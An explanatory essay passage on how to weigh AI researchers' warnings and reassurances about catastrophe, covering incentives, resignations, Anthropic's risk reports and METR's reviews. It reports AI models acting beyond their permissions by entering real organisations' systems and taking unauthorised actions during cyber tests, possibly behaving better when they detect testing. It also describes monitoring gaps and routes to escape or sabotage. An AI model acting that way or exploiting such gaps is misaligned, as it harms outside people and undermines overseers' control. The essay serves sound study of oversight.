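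The respondents do not seem to have connected speed with danger. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates they forecast moved 13 years earlier, but their mean estimate of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Perhaps they had good reasons to think the timing made no difference. Or 5% may simply be what people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. If so, the number would barely change with new evidence, and its stability over seven years would be no sign that it is accurate.

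Some predictions in the 2023 survey are more directly about control of AI than the predicted dates are, and they can soon be checked. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of a typical leading AI system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices, and about 61% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. If they prove right, that would be modest evidence that researchers can foresee the difficulties of controlling AI even when they cannot foresee how fast it will advance.

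## Do AI researchers gain or lose by warning of catastrophe?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, while some of their researchers were saying that AI might kill everyone. Some sceptics regard such warnings as advertising, or as a bid for rules that would keep rivals out. Others think almost all the financial incentives in the field favour reassurance. Professors, employees, executives and safety researchers have different things to gain and lose, so a claim about motives may be true of one group but not another.

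### How a warning could pay

Warning about a technology can also advertise it. Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, called this "criti-hype", in which critics accept a company's boasts about its technology but present the promised benefits as dangers. Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, was complaining about academics and journalists, but the idea also fits companies that describe their own products as dangerous. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, cites the writer Cory Doctorow's example of Meta, whose investors like to hear that the company can make people buy things. Critics who denounce this "mind-control ray" therefore help to sell the shares. By the same reasoning, a model that might end civilisation sounds capable of a great deal of profitable work.

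Warnings could also lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Both men had interests of their own, since Meta gave its models away and Ng ran and invested in AI businesses that strict rules might have burdened.

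Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that rich donors who fear extinction had steered research towards their own concerns. Open Philanthropy's grants show that this money exists. Gebru and Emily Bender also charged that warnings of catastrophe, such as the pause letter, draw attention from present harms. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel similarly complains that academic critics prefer to study fashionable new inventions and neglect the technologies that do the most harm now.

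The claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from immediate harms is the easiest of these to test, and the best evidence is against it. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments do not show how legislators or funders divide their time and money, which matters more. Bengio, who has worked on both kinds of harm, told the journalist Garrison Lovely that people do not have to choose between them.

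### How reassurance could pay

Bengio (2026) described the opposite pressure. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers, he admitted that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years through "motivated reasoning" because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. This is only one person's memory, but it matches Pollack's remark that he would have explained away his worries about recombinant DNA if they had threatened his own experiments.

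Building AI attracts far more money than warning about it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. That month Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the safety non-profit that Bengio had founded the year before. Anthropic had raised roughly 700 times as much. The comparison is weak evidence about any one person's incentives, however, because someone who works for a safety charity depends on safety funding.

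Equity gives employees a more direct reason to keep quiet. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. When journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take anyone's shares back. The agreements are better evidence than most claims about motive because they set out in writing what employees could lose by speaking.

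### Company staff

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They asked companies not to punish staff who raised concerns, and wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, evidently because they thought speaking openly would harm them.

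Two years later, many more were willing to speak. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Speaking out had probably become less risky, which makes each signature weaker as a statement against interest, but so many signatories are harder to dismiss as a disgruntled few.

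Jacob Coxon made a clearer sacrifice. He had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 with a public post saying that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He therefore had no reason to inflate the company's value. Nor was he promoting a new employer, since he was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

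Money is a poor explanation for what Coxon did. He still owned OpenAI shares, which might rise in value if Anthropic suffered, but he criticised OpenAI more harshly. Fame is another possible motive, since his post attracted more than 115 million views.

Much of his post was about what his colleagues believed, and two of them confirmed it under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at over 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, AI companies differ from NASA, where managers were far more confident than engineers. But Marks was giving his impression, and both he and Hubinger work on safety.

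David Robinson left OpenAI a month after Coxon left Anthropic, and he risked more damage to his reputation. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so when he said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", he was partly criticising a process he had helped to run. He argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Outsiders can judge that argument without knowing his motives. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

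His finances still attracted suspicion. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), describes online critics who joked that people in AI find their conscience once they have made their fortune. One suggested that everyone who publicly resigns on principle should disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. That rule is sensible and should apply equally to those who stay and offer reassurance. Someone who speaks only after getting rich has given up less, but may also be the first person financially secure enough to be frank.

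Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, objected that nobody could judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information it was. There is no public evidence that OpenAI dismissed the three for warning about danger, though the news may have made others more careful about what they say.

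### Academics

Geoffrey Hinton was working for both a university and Google when he resigned from the company in May 2023. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. When Ng blamed large companies for the fear of extinction, Hinton cited his own resignation as counterevidence. This is a good reply to the claim that all such warnings serve the companies. But Hinton was 75, and Google had bought his start-up ten years earlier, so he had less to lose by leaving than a junior researcher would have had.

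Professors who do not build the largest models lose little if governments restrict those models, and may gain influence as advisers. In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio were among 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make security breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Such a regulator would presumably need scientific advice, some of it from people like them.

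Academics also have reasons to reassure, because many depend on companies for grants, computing power or jobs for their students. Company researchers in the London survey held calmer views, which suggests that employers influence researchers' views but does not show that company grants sway professors.

### Executives

The theory that warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising best fits the chief executives of AI companies, whose motives are also the hardest to judge. The State of AI, a little-known website, argued that talk of extinction had done Anthropic little harm because it set the company apart from less cautious competitors. Nobody has a good measure of how many customers or recruits such talk attracted. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly while its leaders were warning of disaster, but so did OpenAI's value, and useful products would explain both.

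Anthropic's share prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, offers a better test, because investors are the audience that hype should impress. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, about four and a half times the length of Meta's, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

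But Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, thought it played the danger down "quite a lot" because it mentioned extinction only briefly. Nolan and Mills compared Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compared the filing with Anthropic's usual warnings. If investors found those warnings attractive, the company had a reason to emphasise them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) likewise treated the end of civilisation as an awkward risk to disclose to investors.

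The extinction warning in Anthropic's prospectus also protects the company, because American law lets investors sue a company that leaves a serious known risk out of such a document. Still, the warning suggests that the company's lawyers saw extinction as more than a slogan.

Anthropic lost business in another dispute because of its caution. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This shows that a company will sometimes give up business for a principle, but the dispute was about military use, not warnings of extinction.

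The companies' record on legislation only partly supports the theory of regulatory capture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, which is what a company seeking protection from rivals might do. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Anthropic had asked for amendments, obtained some, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

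SB 1047 would have applied to the largest developers and spared most small ones, so it would not have helped the large companies keep out start-ups. One would expect companies that simply dislike regulation to oppose it. Bengio complained that year that technology lobbies were pushing against "any kind of governance intervention", according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported the bill, which is a reason not to treat a company's position as its researchers' opinion.

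### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued the companies, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to compete less and that customers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

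The suit shows that supporting a slowdown can bring legal trouble, which counts against the idea that warnings are free publicity. But the plaintiffs' theory also suggests how the companies might profit. If every developer slows down at once, none loses customers to a faster rival, as a company slowing down alone could, and all can spend less on competing.

The plaintiffs accept that difference. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled its safety through private agreements. People who oppose the companies evidently also benefit from warning of extinction.

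A company that makes a sacrifice on its own therefore gives better evidence of sincerity than one that calls for everyone to act. The record is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins at other organisations. But OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model in August, and Anthropic had removed a pledge to stop development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did. AI leaders signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump at the end of September, according to Сизов's *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (2026).

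### Safety researchers

People whose job is to reduce the danger have the clearest interest in warning about it. In an open letter in October 2026, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies, and wrote that groups like LawZero, his own organisation, needed time "and people like you". If they took his advice, LawZero could recruit some of them. Warnings can also attract money, as the governments' grant to LawZero shows.

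The order of events suggests that money did not create Yoshua Bengio's concern. By his account, he changed his mind about the risks after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He signed the public warnings of 2023 and founded LawZero two years later. Funding may still affect what he says now, since the head of a safety organisation would find it hard to say that the problem had turned out to be small.

Joe Benton's case is similar. He left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. Funders will value METR's work more if they believe him. But he already had a safety job at a far richer employer, so the move is weak evidence that he was after money.

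### Boundary-work on every side

Gieryn expected boundary-work to occur between specialties within a science as well as between science and its rivals. All three kinds of boundary-work he described are easy to find in the AI dispute.

The 400 scientists who asked for a regulator were claiming expertise over policy, which he would call expansion. Amodei claimed some of the same authority for the companies when he proposed that they negotiate a slowdown among themselves, with the government doing little more than allowing it. LeCun and Ng opposed such restrictions, defending developers' freedom to decide for themselves. Coxon is an exception because he argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

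Scientists seeking a monopoly treat their rivals as what Gieryn calls "pseudo" scientists or "amateurs". LeCun called fears that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous", and the 2009 panel had blamed novelists and film-makers for similar fears. People who warn of catastrophe more often accuse their opponents of denial or self-interest. This has much the same effect as calling them unscientific, because it gives listeners a reason to ignore an argument without answering it.

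Blaming outsiders to protect autonomy is just as common. Anthropic's prospectus mentions criminals who misuse its models and authoritarian governments that might use AI for surveillance. Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* criticised the companies for presenting themselves as locked in a race. LeCun also blamed rival companies for trying to control AI.

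By contrast, Bengio wrote that his own research had helped to create the danger, and Anthropic told investors that its models might act harmfully without human intervention. The July letter is a bigger problem for the theory because its 1,300 signatories asked the government to help slow the work they are paid to do, which would reduce their income and freedom. However, they asked for every company to slow down together, so they would lose less than by stopping alone.

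### A sceptical view that does not depend on motive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will bring catastrophe, but their argument does not depend on whether those who warn of it are lying or greedy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a powerful invention changes the world only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads at a similar pace, societies will have time to notice and correct problems.

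They apply this to misalignment too. They expect that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important jobs, where dangerous habits would show up, before anyone gives it control of something important. They also think people can control AI without perfecting its aims, by monitoring it, limiting its access and keeping ways to shut it off, as engineers do with other machines. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI to a few trusted developers, because restricting it would concentrate power.

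The break-ins of 2026 don't fit part of this argument well. Models attacked real companies while their developers were still testing them, before any customer had trusted them with important work. Anthropic also says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. Slow adoption in hospitals or factories would offer little protection against a danger that began inside an AI company. But the companies discovered the break-ins and paused some training, and nobody lost control permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents with a normal technology to go roughly this way.

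Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also have interests, since they wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and are known for disputing exaggerated claims about AI. These interests have no bearing on how long factories took to adopt electric motors, or on whether AI companies will adopt their own products much faster.

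## What did outside reviewers find in AI companies' assessments of their own models?

AI companies also publish long safety assessments of their own models, and outsiders can check the arguments in them without knowing anyone's motives. METR, the testing organisation that Benton joined, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. It has repeatedly agreed that the risk was low but found that Anthropic had not shown this.

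### System cards and risk reports

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to support the decision to release it. The card covers what the model can do, how staff tested it and what misbehaviour they saw. In a risk report, a company considers whether its models, including those that only its own staff use, could contribute to a catastrophe. The report supports the decision to keep developing and using them.

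In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models acting on their own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, one of the two internal reviewers, later estimated the chance of human extinction at over 10%. His estimate is compatible with the report's finding because the report covered only the models of summer 2025.

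### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had by 15 July. The most capable was Model 2, an unreleased model slightly stronger overall than the company's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low" previously. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

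Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe, six of which would begin inside the company. A misaligned model might, for example, deliberately do poor work on safety research, tamper with the training of its successors, or copy itself to outside computers. The risk from each kind of misalignment depends on how likely it is, how much harm it would cause, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

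| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in certain circumstances | The expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present everywhere | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs. If that claim is right, the lack of signs of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Otherwise it is weak evidence, and several of the other claims also fail, just as several of Fouchier's flu precautions would fail if nobody noticed an accident.

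Anthropic acknowledged the problem. Three of the four limitations it listed are ways it could miss evidence: its models might be better at hiding things than it believes, might recognise tests more often than it believes, or might misbehave only in circumstances that are hard to find. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also highlights practices that the company disclosed, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These admissions make Anthropic look more honest, but they weaken the case for a low risk rating.

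### What METR saw

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

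The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This second criticism is more serious, because an assessment that would find low risk either way gives readers little evidence about the actual risk.

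Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of what monitors miss could help someone evade monitoring. Still, people who read only the public version had no way of knowing that it gave too favourable a picture.

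The reviewers also have ties to the industry. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. These ties are a reason for caution about METR's agreement that the risk was low, but they hardly explain its criticisms, which it made in a text that Anthropic could have blocked.

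### Incidents that the tests did not predict

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's models entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to their surroundings as simulated.

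In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the most serious incident from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the signs that the systems were real were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

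By then the company knew of a fourth incident. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some relevant ones, which staff found while assembling material for METR's outside investigation. A much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no aims beyond the assigned tasks. This fits its claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities, although a search for visible signs would miss well-hidden misconduct. The incidents weaken the August argument more where it relies on detection. Testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and one new type of monitor would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

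In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Because the access was intentional, a configuration error cannot explain these actions. Newer models have behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because training has improved or because the models detect when they are being tested. The improvement would be much less reassuring if the second explanation were correct.

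### Other developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate without permission. METR published the assessment as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

METR later tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. It estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has fixed, but METR has not checked the fixes.

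In August, Anthropic argued that a model trying to cause harm would probably try several times, and that monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. The strength of this argument depends heavily on where the gaps in monitoring fall. Suppose monitors cover 75% of activity and catch everything they cover. If the gaps fall at random, three attempts will all go unnoticed about 1.6% of the time. If the gaps always fall on the same agents, all three will go unnoticed 25% of the time. The average coverage rate is the same in both cases, so it does not show which is closer to the truth.

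More of the published criticism here concerns Anthropic than OpenAI, Google or Meta. That does not mean Anthropic's models are the most dangerous, because a 186-page argument gives critics more to find fault with than a short assurance does.

### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

METR had previously agreed with a company's conclusion without accepting the reasoning behind it. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research as very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public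 accounts of the model automating a key field.

In a case like this, the verdict is only as credible as the reviewer's own reasons for it, and only for as long as those reasons hold. METR's main reason in October 2026 was that the models were not capable enough, which becomes a weaker reason with each more capable model. If METR had agreed because of the safeguards instead, its agreement would have been a better guide to the next model. The physicists at Brookhaven also kept their conclusion after withdrawing some of their claims, but their collider, unlike AI models, was not becoming more powerful every few months.

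This reason already appears to be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The reviewer's agreement is not a second measurement either. For the misalignment review, METR had only Anthropic's report. It saw far more for a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the published version, saying it might help competitors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore gives METR's main conclusions about risk without most of the evidence for them, and adds that much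 of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who distrust Anthropic's judgement have to rely on METR's instead, much as readers of the Corson report had to trust the panel members who had seen the secret intelligence.

### Could companies calculate the chance of losing control?

Anthropic and METR both expressed their verdicts in words such as "low". In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that companies calculate a probability instead. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* describes this "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's reported limit for the Trinity test. Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to "feel good about it",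 and hoped that agreement among several companies' calculations would create political pressure for safety measures.

Tegmark calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would be a threat, according to PC Gamer. He was considering a superintelligence that nobody has built, while Anthropic's "low" estimate was for the models it had in July 2026, so the two don't contradict each other.

AI researchers have no equivalent of the energy balance that the weapons physicists calculated for burning air. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught a model to pass them. She adds that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over a few months, because nobody knows whether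 AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become far more powerful.

Readers could get very different risk estimates from Anthropic's argument. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 0.5% chance that severe misalignment is present everywhere in a model, then put the chance that such a model would attempt something catastrophic at 10% and the chance that safeguards "somewhat likely" to work would fail at 20%. Multiplied together, these give a risk of one in 10,000. Another reader might choose 5%, 50% and 40%, which give one in 100. These figures are invented, but all fit Anthropic's wording.

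A calculation would at least make the assumptions visible, as Fouchier's did. Companies can already measure some of the quantities they would need, such as the share of agents' activity that they monitor and how often their monitors catch misbehaviour that testers have planted. But nobody has data on how often a system much more capable than today's would try to escape control, or how often it would succeed. A Compton constant published now would mostly reflect the opinion of the company's staff, and several companies using the same method could agree on a wrong number.

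Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a similar incident at OpenAI, wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone tries to verify claims about safety. Scientists outside the companies could then judge the risk themselves. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they would gain much less than the companies' employees from faster development.

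## How much weight should an outsider give a community's own verdict?

Few people can check a calculation about white dwarfs or a 186-page argument about AI models, so the rest have to decide whom to believe, often when the experts contradict one another. Philosophers have proposed ways to do this without becoming an expert, but some of these methods don't work for a catastrophe that has never happened.

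### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each side, third parties' opinions of the experts (including their credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but they can see whether only one side answers objections. In the flu dispute, someone who knew no virology could have noticed that Fouchier accepted three of his critics' points without recalculating his total. Goldman warns that this kind of evidence can mislead, because a practised debater can seem better informed than a real expert.

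Alvin Goldman thought track records might be an outsider's best evidence of who is an expert. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Predictions of human extinction can't be confirmed this way, because nobody would survive to check a correct one. Credentials are also weaker evidence here. A doctorate is good evidence of expertise if the people who award it have proved their own, but nobody has a record of controlling machines more capable than people.

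Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have influenced the results, or they may have paid only for studies of drugs they expected to do well.

A bias is harder to detect when a whole field shares it. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for money might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. The same bias would then affect their agreement and credentials. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and casts doubt on whether novices can reliably reach better-justified views by rating the experts.

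### When a consensus is evidence

Researchers can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus is good evidence when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gives three conditions:

- The people who agree mean the same thing and use the same standards of evidence.
- Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion.
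- The group is socially diverse, with members who have different backgrounds and sources of money.

To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, backed by several kinds of study. The consensus would look convincing until someone discovered that tobacco companies had helped to pay for all the studies.

He also describes failures. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the main cause was a bacterium. A respected scientist seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies profited from treatments that patients had to keep taking. These separate influences all pushed doctors towards the same mistake. In 1956, geneticists writing for the National Academy of Sciences hid major disagreements about safe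 levels of radiation. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

A community can still have a consensus when a few members dissent. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all of them will accept it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it about 99% of the time.

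The assurances about CERN's collider do fairly well on Miller's first two conditions but badly on diversity, because everyone in the safety group worked in the same division of the laboratory. The 2023 statement on extinction from AI has the opposite problem. Its signatories included professors and rival executives, but they did not have to agree on how AI might cause extinction. Miller stresses that a consensus can fail his test and still be right. When a consensus fails, the agreement adds nothing to the reasons behind it, so outsiders have to judge those reasons separately.

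### How the cost of error matters

Even a sound consensus that something is "safe" doesn't show how sure the researchers had to be before they used the word. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. A factory needs strong evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, but much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they exploded the first bomb, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

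If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L, so the threshold falls as the possible loss grows. A $10 million precaution against a $10 billion loss is worth taking at any probability above one in 1,000. If the possible loss is only $100 million, the probability has to exceed one in 10.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists should report probabilities and leave other people to decide what to accept. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that 1% is the right figure, which also takes a judgement about how much evidence is enough. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that defenders of Rudner's conclusion have not refuted Jeffrey. Whoever is right, an outsider is better off with a probability than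 with the word "safe", because the people who bear the risk can then apply their own threshold.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, CERN's chief science officer told *The New Yorker* that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero instead of very small. The wording became stronger as it passed from one group to the next. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's policy committee called the result "proof". The physicists had some excuse, since the public can easily mistake an upper limit on the probability of disaster for an estimate of it.

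In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that people who want to dismiss an extinction risk from AI should bear the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing a real danger would do far more harm than wrongly taking a false one seriously. This is a good argument about what to do, but it can't show that the danger is likely, since even a 1% chance may justify expensive precautions. The evidence needed also depends on the precaution, because an inspection is much less disruptive than a permanent ban.

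### What a warning or a reassurance is worth

A listener who wants a probability still has to decide how far a community's statement should change it. Write D for a real danger and S for the statement. By Bayes' rule,

odds of D after S = odds of D before S × P(S | D) / P(S | not D)

The fraction is the probability that the community would make the statement if the danger were real, divided by the probability that it would make it if the danger were not. Suppose researchers would issue a warning 50% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. All figures in this example are invented. The warning multiplies the odds of danger by 5, so a listener who had put the probability at 5% should raise it to about 21%.

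Suppose worried people are more likely to join the field, so that it would warn 40% of the time even without a danger. The same warning then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.25 and raises the listener's estimate from 5% to about 6%.

The same rule applies to reassurances. Suppose researchers who do not warn always reassure. The first group would then reassure 50% of the time when the danger is real and 90% of the time when it is not. Its reassurance multiplies the odds of danger by 0.56, which lowers a 5% probability to 2.8%. The worried group would reassure 50% of the time when the danger is real and 60% when it is not, so its reassurance lowers 5% only to 4.2%. The table adds two groups with strong interests.

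| Group | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | A warning multiplies the odds by | A reassurance multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strong selection or interest | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| Worried people join | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Livelihood depends on the danger | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Livelihood depends on the work continuing | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 |

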